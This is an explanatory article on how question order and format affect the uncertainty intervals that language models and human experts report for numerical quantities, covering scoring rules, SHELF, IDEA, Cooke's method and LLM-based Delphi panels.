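# How the order and form of questions change the uncertainty language models report about quantities

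## Reported uncertainty about a quantity and how it is scored

Eliciting uncertainty means asking someone to estimate an unknown number and to say how far off the estimate might be. Risk analysts and engineers traditionally put such questions to human experts in structured interviews. Many people now put them to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The models answer readily, but their answers depend partly on how the questions are asked.

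*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) contains 1,000 forecasting questions, including one about the annual silver supply deficit in million ounces. For a year whose figure has not yet been published, a model asked for the lower and upper bounds of a 90% range might answer 80 to 120. The same model, asked for a best guess and then a 90% range around it, might answer 60 to 150. These two answers cannot both be the model's 90% range.

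Those two answers are invented, but researchers have measured similar differences. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, rough estimation questions. When the model wrote out its 90% intervals, 63% of them contained the true answer. When the researchers built the intervals from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, 85% did. The model and the nominal 90% were the same in both cases, but the elicitation protocol differed. An elicitation protocol is the fixed set of questions, with their order and answer format, that an investigator uses to obtain someone's uncertainty about a quantity.

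### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The 50% quantile is the median. Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, thinks the silver figure is equally likely to be above or below 100, with a 5% chance of being under 50 and a 5% chance of being over 200. The 5% quantile is then 50, the median is 100 and the 95% quantile is 200. The tails are the regions below the 5% quantile and above the 95% quantile.

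A lognormal distribution fits these three numbers exactly. The logarithm of the quantity follows the bell-shaped normal curve, so half the median and twice the median are equally far from the median on a log scale. The parameters here are μ = ln 100 ≈ 4.605 and σ = ln 2 / 1.645 ≈ 0.421. The quartiles are about 75 and 133, and the long upper tail raises the mean to about 109. The shape suits quantities that cannot be negative and are occasionally very large. In *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), models that could choose a distribution always picked a normal, a beta or a lognormal.

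The range from 50 to 200 is the central 90% interval of this belief. Its nominal level, the probability with which it is supposed to contain the true value, is 90%. Coverage is the share of questions on which the interval contains the true value. A forecaster is calibrated if coverage equals the nominal level at every level, so that 90% of the 90% intervals and half of the 50% intervals contain the true value. Calibration is a property of forecasts over many questions, and a small set of questions measures it poorly. Even over 100 independent questions, the coverage of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

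Overconfidence here means reporting intervals that are too narrow for their nominal level. Psychologists also call this overprecision. A forecaster who holds the belief above but reports 80 to 120 as a 90% interval is very overconfident, because that range contains only 37% of the probability. Language models are usually overconfident, sometimes badly. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) measured coverage between 9% and 44% for nominal 95% intervals.

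A forecaster can get high coverage by reporting very wide intervals. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth but is useless. Forecasts therefore need a second property, sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) argue that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated.

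### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the truth falls outside the interval).

Lower is better. At 90%, α is 0.1 and the multiplier 2/α is 20. Let the silver figure come out at 130. The interval 80 to 120 has a width of 40 and misses by 10, so it scores 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. The interval 60 to 150 contains the truth and pays only for its width, 90. Gneiting and Raftery trace the rule to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and some papers call it the Winkler score. (Their own version has the sign reversed, so that higher is better.)

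A score is proper if a forecaster expects the best average result when she reports what she believes. The interval score has this property. Raising the upper bound by one unit adds one point for the extra width, but removes 20 points of penalty whenever the truth lies above the bound, because the miss is then one unit shorter. These effects balance on average when the truth has a one in twenty chance of lying above the bound, so the best upper bound is the 95% quantile. By the same argument, the best lower bound is the 5% quantile. The table shows the calculation for the lognormal belief.

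| Reported as a 90% interval | Share of the belief inside | Score if the truth is 130 | Average score if the belief is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 37% | 240 | 429 |
| 60 to 150 | 72% | 90 | 253 |
| 50 to 200 | 90% | 150 | 199 |
| 40 to 250 | 97% | 210 | 224 |

On the single question where the true value is 130, the interval 60 to 150 scores better than the honest interval. Over many questions, the honest interval scores better than a narrower or wider one, and narrowing it hurts the score more than widening it.

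The interval score is guaranteed to reward honest reporting only when the nominal level is fixed. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) gives an example with a quantity equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The correct 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95, the correct 80% interval 0.90, and the correct 2% interval 0.51. All three are honest reports of the same belief, so comparing interval scores across levels is meaningless, and an expert free to choose the level would choose a tiny one to lower the expected score.

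The score also depends on scale, so in a benchmark that mixes silver deficits with national budgets, the budgets dominate the average. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the bounds and the true value before applying the formula. For a true value of 130, the interval 80 to 120 then scores about 2.0 and the interval 60 to 150 about 0.9, whatever the unit.

### Scoring a whole distribution

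Where a forecaster gives a full distribution, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Here F(x) is the probability that the forecast assigns to values at or below x, y is the true value, and 1{x ≥ y} is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at y. The CRPS is the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and that step, added up over all x. It is a proper score in the same unit as the quantity, and lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

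If the truth is 130, the lognormal belief has a CRPS of about 17.6 million ounces, while a flat guess of "100" scores 30. Suppose a more confident forecaster has the same median, but 5% and 95% quantiles of 71 and 141. Her score is better than that of the first belief if the truth is 100 (5.0 against 10.1), slightly worse if it is 130 (18.7 against 17.6), and clearly worse if it is 200 (86 against 69). A good average CRPS can come from a well-placed median as much as from tails of the right length, so it does not by itself establish that a forecaster is calibrated.

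Many forecasts give only a few quantiles. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes a weighted interval score for these forecasts. It averages the error of the median with the interval scores at several levels, each multiplied by α/2. With many evenly spaced levels, the score approaches the CRPS. A rough version uses only the median and one 90% interval, and gives a score of 15 for the lognormal belief when the true value is 130.

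### Where the order of questions can act

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word or number) at a time. The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. If an answer begins "lower bound 50", that 50 is part of the text the model uses to choose the digits of the median. Elicitation order, the sequence in which the parts of a distribution come up, can therefore affect the numbers. Anchoring, the pull of a number already seen or stated on a later estimate, is also possible.

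The order in which a model writes a lower bound l and a median m can affect its answers because real models are not perfectly consistent. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of writing a particular pair is P(l) × P(m given l), which equals P(m) × P(l given m), so a perfectly consistent model would produce each pair with the same probability in either order. *OrderGPT* (2026), a study of models that learn their own writing order, notes that the order determines the context available at each step, how hard each prediction is and how errors spread.

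The order of reasoning and answer within a single response can greatly affect accuracy in arithmetic. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to give the answer before the reasoning instead of after it. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, lost up to 67% of its accuracy, while LLaDA, which refines all parts of a text in parallel, lost at most 14%. These results may not carry over to estimating medians, and the experiment does not show whether intervals would widen or shrink.

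Question order can also matter across the turns of a conversation. The model receives the earlier questions and its replies along with each new question, so a best estimate it gave in the first turn is in its input when it is asked for bounds in the second.

When each question is sent as a separate call, with no memory of the others, the order of the calls cannot affect the answers. But the answers may then be inconsistent. A model could give 90 as the 5% quantile in one call and 85 as the median in the next, although the 5% quantile cannot be higher than the median. Numbers given within one call are never independent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model, asked for five estimates of one probability, wrote 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The model wrote these numbers together as an ascending list, so it would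 be a mistake to treat them as five draws from a distribution.

There is little evidence about the effect of question order alone. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) comes closest. One group of its trials began with the likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis), and the other began with the prior and posterior (the probabilities before and after the evidence). Changing the order shifted the reported priors and posteriors in both people and models, most of all in Claude. But these were probabilities of events, and no published experiment seems to have varied only the order of questions about the median and tails of a numerical quantity.

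Comparing existing benchmarks cannot fill the gap, because they differ in more than order. Hobor and colleagues ask for the value, then the lower bound, then the upper bound. Qin and Andriushchenko ask for the lower bound, then the median, then the upper bound, but they also use different questions, models and nominal levels. Format also has effects apart from order. In a second study, Jhang (2026, *Hearsay or Fact?*) found that asking for five weighted probabilities instead of one reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale in all 15 model configurations, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. The nominal level stated in the prompt matters too. Qin and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.4's intervals covered 68% of the true values when the prompt named no level and 75% when it named 90%.

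### Temperature and hidden reasoning

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature T, the software raises every candidate's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Two candidates at 80% and 20% become 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time. A distribution built from repeated answers then has almost no spread, although lowering the temperature adds no information about the quantity.

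Temperature has less effect on an interval that the model states outright, because it influences which interval the model writes but does not directly control the interval's width. Renda and colleagues varied the temperature of GPT-4o on this kind of task and found that it did not materially change the accuracy or calibration of the model's stated distributions.

Hidden reasoning makes question order harder to control. Many current models write a long working text before the visible answer, often out of the user's sight, and everything they write afterward depends on it. If a prompt asks for the bounds before the median, the model may present them in that order after already settling on a median of 100 in its working text. The prompt then controls only the order in which the final estimates appear. An experimenter who wants to control the order in which the model forms its estimates has to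 switch the reasoning off or at least inspect it.

Evidence on whether more reasoning improves calibration is mixed. Hobor and colleagues found wider intervals at higher reasoning effort but no significant change in coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko gave models forecasting questions with background information. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

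### Calibrated and faithful

Coverage compares a report with the world. A report is faithful if it agrees with the uncertainty that the model shows by other measures, such as the scatter of its repeated answers or its internal states. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction between factual accuracy, which requires a match with the external world, and faithful uncertainty, which requires a match with the model's internal state.

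Faithfulness and calibration can occur separately. Suppose a model answers many questions like the silver one repeatedly, nearly all its answers to each question fall within 20% of their median, and it reports intervals covering just that range. Its reports are faithful, but if the truth lies outside half of the intervals, they are also badly overconfident. An engineer can widen every interval until nine in ten contain the truth. The wider intervals will be calibrated at that level but will no longer match the spread of the model's answers.

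*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a real case, again with probabilities of being right rather than with quantities. When a forecasting model stated 93% confidence, it was correct 70% of the time. The researchers also trained a probe, a small statistical readout of the model's internal activations, to predict whether the answer was correct. The probe's average gap between confidence and actual success was 0.044, less than half of the 0.093 for the stated confidence. So the model's activations contained better information about its reliability than its stated confidence did. However, the probe learned from answers already marked right or wrong, and a signal extracted with that help is not quite the same as something the model believes.

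For numbers, a check of faithfulness can look like a check of calibration. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports coverage close to 90% for 90% intervals predicted from a model's hidden states, but this is the share of the model's own repeated answers that fell within the intervals. The result is evidence about faithfulness but doesn't show whether the model is calibrated.

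### The four protocols

In a bounds-first protocol, the investigator asks the model for lower and upper bounds before any central estimate. In a best-estimate-first protocol, the model gives a median or best guess and then bounds around it. In whole-distribution elicitation, the model gives many quantiles, the probabilities of a set of bins, or parameters such as the μ and σ of a lognormal in one answer. In sampling-based elicitation, the investigator asks the same question many times or reads off the token probabilities, then builds the distribution from the results, so the model need not state a range.

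## How SHELF and Delphi order their questions, with people and with models

Statisticians and risk analysts developed bounds-first questioning for human experts long before anyone tried it on a language model. It is the first step in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. A facilitator uses SHELF to turn what a group of experts knows about an uncertain quantity into one probability distribution. Its developers say it needs only trivial changes to work with a single expert, so it is an obvious candidate for use with a single model.

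### A SHELF session

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a session he ran in July 2014 for a project that the UK Department of Health had commissioned. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, estimated the percentage change by 2035 in the rate of long-term illnesses, such as diabetes and heart disease, among people aged 85 and over. They started on this quantity only at 14:15, because training, a practice elicitation and a review of the evidence took up the morning.

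The experts receive training because few of them have ever had to state a median or a quartile. The evidence dossier collects the most relevant data in one document, and the experts can add to it before the meeting. The dossier counters the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge from whatever comes to mind most easily. The group then agrees on an exact definition of the quantity.

Next, each expert writes down some numbers privately. In the quartile method, the order is:

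1. A plausible range, from a lower bound L to an upper bound U. The expert should find it very surprising if the true value lay outside it.
2. The median M.
3. The quartiles. The lower quartile divides the region below M into two equally likely parts, and the upper quartile does the same above M.

Before moving on to the median, the facilitator challenges the range by asking experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. An expert who would find the report believable, rather than assume it was wrong, should widen the range. The facilitator also looks for the lowest L and the highest U in the room and asks everyone to reconsider, so experts may learn a little about each other's views before giving a median.

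O'Hagan gives two reasons for this order. First, thinking about the full range of possibilities at the outset helps to counter overconfidence. Second, the order limits anchoring. Experts who state a best estimate first may not move far enough from it when they set the bounds. Stating the bounds first gives them an anchor on each side of the median, and the effects of the two anchors should roughly cancel.

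The second reason rests on argument rather than measurement, although psychologists have tested the order itself in separate experiments. The argument works best for symmetrical beliefs. The lognormal belief about the silver deficit, for example, has a median of 100, and its plausible range is about 38 to 266 if it runs from the 1% to the 99% quantile. The midpoint of that range is 152, so an expert pulled equally towards both ends would drift upward from 100.

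SHELF assigns no nominal probability to the plausible range, because O'Hagan doubts that people can tell a 95% bound from an "almost sure" one. He asked people on one of his courses to imagine taking a taxi to Heathrow Airport and to give two upper limits for the journey time, a 95% bound and a plausible bound. About half gave the 95% bound first, and the rest gave the plausible bound first. The first answer averaged about 90 minutes whichever bound it was, and people then adjusted up for the plausible bound or down for the 95% bound. The 95% bound was therefore lower when it came second. This was a single small sample, but it shows a direct effect of question order on a reported tail.

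### Fitted curves, discussion and the impartial observer

The SHELF software fits a standard curve, such as a normal, gamma or lognormal, to each expert's median and quartiles. It ignores the plausible range unless the curve needs fixed end points. The tails therefore depend mostly on which curve is chosen. A lognormal fitted to the median and quartiles of the silver belief reproduces its 90% interval of 50 to 200, whereas a normal curve fitted to the same three judgments gives about 31 to 173. The question about extremes affects the tails mainly by influencing the expert's later answers.

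The facilitator then shows everyone's judgments to the group. The experts explain their reasons, citing the dossier where possible, and argue about the differences between their judgments. O'Hagan advises facilitators to bring in the quieter members and not to count an argument twice because two people make it.

The experts judge what a "rational impartial observer" (RIO) might reasonably believe after seeing their answers and hearing the discussion. They do not have to agree with each other. RIO would see some merit in every expert's view but give more weight to the better arguments. The final distribution therefore represents the beliefs of an imaginary person. It may be well calibrated, but it is not designed to match what any one expert believes.

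For this last stage, O'Hagan recommends switching to fixed-value questions, which give a value and ask for a probability. (Fixed-probability questions, such as those about the median and quartiles, do the reverse.) The facilitator picks three values and asks what probability RIO would give to the quantity being above or below each of them. SHELF keeps these questions out of the private round because the chosen values would act as anchors. By the group stage the experts have already heard many numbers, so three more should do little harm.

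O'Hagan showed that question order can change the probabilities people give, using a question about the number of Muslims in England and Wales in the 2011 census. Participants gave the probability that the number was above 8 million and the probability that it was above 2 million, in random order, without seeing the second question in advance. About 90 people answered in each order, spread over ten courses. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities, on average, for both thresholds.

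In the 2014 session, the group put the probability of an increase above 4% at 0.2, although only one expert had individually put it below 0.25. O'Hagan says the experts had reasons that are missing from the written record. If a group's distribution is narrower than the experts' earlier disagreement would justify, that can be a sign of groupthink, and the facilitator is supposed to challenge it. The group finally accepted a lognormal curve shifted to start at −2%.

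O'Hagan reports that in his experience experts have never failed to agree on RIO's distribution. But when the drug company GSK used SHELF for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016, some groups could not put their own beliefs aside or had valid and fundamental disagreements (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017, *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*). The facilitators then recorded two or more distributions, with the reasoning for each.

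### Chips in bins

SHELF also offers the roulette method, in which the expert gives a plausible range and then places chips in about ten bins that divide it. Each chip represents an equal share of the probability, so with 20 chips each is worth 5%. For the silver belief and five bins of width 50 starting at 25, an expert would place about 5, 9, 4, 1 and 1 chips. The last chip puts 5% of the probability above 225, compared with under 3% in the belief, so a small number of chips describes the tails only coarsely.

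O'Hagan prefers quartiles or tertiles (two values that cut the range into three equally likely parts) because people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see. He asked one class, another small sample, how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. A single category of "less than 60" received an average probability of 0.077, but when he split it in two, the parts together received 0.104. He also worries that experts arrange the chips into a pleasing shape without thinking hard about the probabilities.

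Dallow and colleagues nevertheless came to prefer roulette, because some GSK experts misunderstood quartiles and gave U-shaped distributions that did not represent their beliefs. Training reduced the problem but did not remove it. The better method for people may depend on whether misunderstanding quantiles or spreading chips evenly distorts their answers more, and neither paper measures that.

### IDEA and Cooke's classical method

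The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also starts with private answers. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* gives the order of questions as lower bound, upper bound, then best estimate. In a common four-step version, experts then state how confident they are that the interval contains the true value. The experts see each other's answers, discuss them, and answer privately a second time. A formula combines the second answers, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

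Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried this with 76 participants in eight groups. They asked about 14 future measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and the discharge of a river. When checked against the true values, the groups' pooled answers were almost always better than individuals' answers, and both improved in the second round.

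Cooke's classical method requires no discussion. Experts usually give a median and a 90% or 95% range. O'Hagan does not specify an order for these, but *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) lists Cooke's method among the protocols that ask for the bounds first. The experts also answer seed questions, whose true values the investigator knows. If an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the true values should fall into the four regions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well the seed answers fit that pattern, and a second score rewards narrow distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight.

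In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) asked three specialists the same ten seed questions about motor neurone disease. Cooke's method gave the specialists weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. Four of the questions asked for a number of cases per 100,000 people instead of a percentage, and the first specialist answered these very differently from the other two. Without those four questions, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, which shows that an expert's influence can depend heavily on a few seed questions.

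SHELF scored 0.64 on a measure of whole distributions where higher is better, compared with 0.51 for equal weights and 0.50 for Cooke's method. Cooke's method had the most accurate medians. SHELF's distributions tended to be the narrowest, which may reflect real learning or overconfidence. The comparison also favored SHELF by giving its group a second attempt. The experts first answered each question alone, and the SHELF group then discussed it with those answers in view, while the two formulas used only the first answers.

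### Delphi and the number seen before the next answer

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts first give independent estimates and written reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically with the group's average or median and the main arguments, and the experts revise their answers. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity keeps a senior or loud expert from dominating.

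Classic Delphi collects single estimates. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted it to collect distributions and specified SHELF's sequence of questions for each round. O'Hagan reports that EFSA's first attempt failed because the experts had not read, or had not fully understood, the emailed instructions. EFSA's panels also use variations of SHELF itself. In *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, the experts agreed on a range as a group before they judged the median and quartiles, so each gave a median after hearing the group's view of the extremes.

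| Protocol | What each expert gives | Contact between experts | How the answers become one distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Plausible range, then median, then quartiles | Open discussion after private answers | The group judges what RIO would believe |
| IDEA | Lower bound, upper bound, best estimate | Discussion between two private rounds | A formula, with equal or performance-based weights |
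| Cooke | Median and a 90% or 95% range | None required | A formula, with weights from seed questions |
| EFSA Delphi | Plausible range, then median, then quartiles | Anonymous summaries between rounds | A formula, such as an equal-weight average |

Delphi's feedback creates an order effect of its own. In the second round, every expert has seen the group's number before answering, just as O'Hagan's participants had seen "8 million". A simple model shows what this can do. Let an expert with a first estimate x move a fraction w of the way toward the group mean m:

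new estimate = (1 − w)x + wm.

If each expert moves a fraction w of the way toward the group mean, the mean stays the same, but the spread of the estimates is multiplied by 1 − w. Suppose five experts put the silver deficit at 70, 90, 100, 120 and 170 million ounces, which gives a mean of 110. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the estimates become 90, 100, 105, 115 and 140. The mean is still 110, but the standard deviation falls from 34 to 17.

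The pooled distribution narrows too. With equal weights, its variance is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. If each expert's own distribution has a standard deviation of 30, the pooled standard deviation falls by a quarter, from 45 to about 34, although no expert has narrowed an interval or learned anything about silver.

Experts may have good reason to move toward the group, since other experts' estimates are evidence and someone far from the rest may have overlooked something. But anchoring also produces convergence, so convergence alone is not enough to tell whether the experts learned or anchored. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites research on human crowds in which seeing other people's predictions can reduce diversity and make the aggregate less accurate. An experimenter could try to separate learning from anchoring by giving some panels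 only the arguments and others only the numbers.

### Naming SHELF in a prompt

An early attempt to apply these methods to models used only their names. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B for distributions of typical effect sizes in psychology. They prompted each model to play an expert, a non-expert or a conference of experts, with or without mentioning SHELF. A single model returned a distribution with its parameters, without separate experts or rounds of feedback.

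Some models gave distributions with heavier tails when the prompt mentioned SHELF, but they did the same when it only asked for an expert or a conference, so the heavier tails cannot be attributed to SHELF's order of questions. GPT-4 centered its distributions on an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, and most other models centered theirs on 0.2 to 0.25. Across the experiments, the choice of model mattered more than the task.

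Selby and colleagues also tested the models on December weather in 25 cities. In many cases the language model's distribution conflicted so badly with the records that a simple statistical model predicted better after only two real observations. All of these language models are old, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of current ones.

### Scalable Delphi

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran Delphi rounds with panels of five copies of one model, each given a different persona. For cybersecurity questions, the personas included a malware reverse engineer, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona received the same evidence and independently gave an estimate with reasons. A separate model instance, the mediator, summarized the numbers and arguments without naming anyone. The personas then revised or confirmed their estimates.

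To measure accuracy, the researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' mean success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

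These results are good, but they are not evidence that Delphi's feedback helps, because the test had only one round and the panel's answer was the mean of five first estimates. The personas also gave plausibility ranges, which often missed the true value even though the central estimates were accurate. The ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals.

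Lorenz and Fritz use the full two-round procedure in their replications of expert studies. In one of these studies, published in 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to ask 22 specialists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level. In the replication, each model persona, like each specialist, gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the components of ice loss and gain, and Lorenz and Fritz pooled the personas' answers with equal weights.

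For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimeters, compared with 120 for the human panel. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human median, while Opus 4.1's was close to it, and the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. All the panels gave distributions with long upper tails that widened with time and warming. Nobody knows the true values yet, so the replication can test agreement with experts but not coverage. The models may also have seen the original study in training.

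The personas kept their conversation history from one quantity to the next, because human experts remember their earlier answers. This makes the comparison fairer but lets earlier answers influence later ones. A model's history is easy to erase, unlike a person's memory, and when Lorenz and Fritz reran the ice-sheet study with newer observations, the panel started without its earlier history. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%.

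### What the rounds did to the spread

The clearest figures on feedback come from a replication of a study about ransomware attacks. Feedback removed most of the disagreement within each panel but little of the disagreement between models. Different personas of the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and by 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it.

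Human experts also converged. A relative measure of spread within the panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts, from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1, and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1, whose panel disagreed little to begin with. About half of the models' written reasons cited the panel mean or other feedback, compared with under 1% of the human experts' reasons.

In one case, the feedback led a persona to abandon the correct answer. A worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was meant to ask for the amount paid when a victim pays, but its wording was ambiguous. In each model's panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The fifth Opus persona read the question as intended and estimated $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was notably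 higher. The fifth persona then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier and should moderate.

The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and wrote that the others were probably answering a different question. The exchange of reasons exposed a misreading, as it is supposed to in Delphi. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, all first-round estimates for the least capable AI in the scenario were within 6% of $550,000. A facilitator in a SHELF session would have tried to settle the definition before anyone gave a number.

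The final spread of such a panel is a poor measure of uncertainty. It understates the variation that the same model showed one round earlier, and nothing in the ransom case suggests that the narrower answer is better calibrated. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and at disagreement between different models.

### Are the personas independent enough?

Averaging helps when the panelists' errors partly cancel. If k estimates are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

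k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Five estimates with uncorrelated errors count as five. With a correlation of 0.9, they count as 1.1, and even an unlimited number of such panelists would add almost nothing more.

Human experts are also far from independent. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis in which 93% of elicitation studies had correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher. At 0.67, five experts are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The case for using Delphi with people therefore also depends on experts knowing different things and telling each other about them, not only on their errors cancelling out.

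Personas of one model share the same training and, in Scalable Delphi, the same evidence. In one replication, replacing the specialist personas with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates by only 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, while the two human panels in the original study had differed by 16.6 points. Different personas can still produce different estimates, but averaging is useful when their errors are weakly correlated, which *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes from spread in the estimates. Prompting one persona to be cautious and another to be bold can create spread without removing a mistake they share.

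Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, compared mixed and same-model groups of three on 202 yes-or-no forecasting questions. A mixed group contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a same-model group contained three instances of one of them. Each model made a forecast, read the whole group's forecasts and reasoning, and then made another forecast. The score was the log loss of the group's median forecast, calculated as minus the logarithm of the probability that forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

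| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Same model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Same model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The one statistically significant gain is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability on the actual outcome from about 61% to 62%. Schneider and Schramm also did not correct for having run four tests. Still, the same-model groups had a second attempt too and did not improve, so a second attempt alone probably does not explain the gain in the mixed groups. The calibration curves showed no clear change. The study covered only probabilities of events, so it cannot show how feedback affects the width of an interval for a quantity.

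Giving each panelist different evidence might restore some of what personas lack. It did not help the same-model groups in this experiment, but the extra information had not made their initial forecasts more accurate, so the panelists had little of value to share. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports other work in which separate evidence prevented herding and led to more substantive revisions. It also notes that Schneider and Schramm did not measure whether the mixed models' errors were more distinct.

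Using different models helps, but they are not independent experts either. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts. Grok 4 was especially useful in their combinations because its predictions were less correlated with the rest. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 come from different companies, yet in both panels four of the five personas misread the ransom question in the same way.

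## Asking for the lower and upper bounds directly

In the simplest protocol, the investigator names a nominal level and asks one model for both bounds, without giving it feedback. An example prompt is "Give a 90% interval for the annual silver supply deficit." The model may reason first, but it gives both bounds in a single answer, and anyone can later check them against the true value.

A request for a 90% interval is slightly ambiguous because the prompt rarely says how to divide the remaining 10% between the two tails. For the lognormal belief about silver, the range from 50 to 200 leaves out 5% on each side. The range from 40 to 178 also contains 90% of the belief and is shorter, but it leaves out almost 9% at the top and only 1.5% at the bottom. A buyer given the second range would underestimate the risk if they assumed that the deficit had a one in twenty chance of exceeding the upper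 bound.

### One interval or two tail questions

Asking about each tail separately removes the ambiguity. The investigator asks for a value that the quantity has a 95% chance of exceeding, then for a value that it has a 95% chance of staying below. These two values bound the central 90% interval. Someone with perfectly consistent probabilities would give the same two numbers if asked for that interval directly.

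People give different numbers when they are asked for each bound separately. In experiments published in 2004, the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared single 80% intervals with separate lower and upper bounds, each given at 90% confidence. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, reports that the single intervals contained the true value 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%. Asking separately closed 18 points of the 41-point gap between 39% and the expected 80%, but people were still clearly overconfident.

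*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes Soll and Klayman's suggestion that people draw on more evidence when they produce each bound separately. A person who is asked only for the lower bound of a silver deficit might think of weak demand from solar-panel makers, and then of mine closures when asked for the upper bound. If asked for "a range" instead, they may think of neither and simply put a margin around the first plausible number.

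Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, also got wider ranges by splitting the question. One group gave both bounds in answer to a single question, while two other groups gave one bound each. Those two groups never stated the opposite bound, so it could not have acted as an anchor, and the effect therefore doesn't depend on the order of the two bounds. In another experiment, asking for "improbable" upper and lower values also widened the range. SHELF's facilitators do something similar when they ask experts to imagine a report that the true value lies outside their range.

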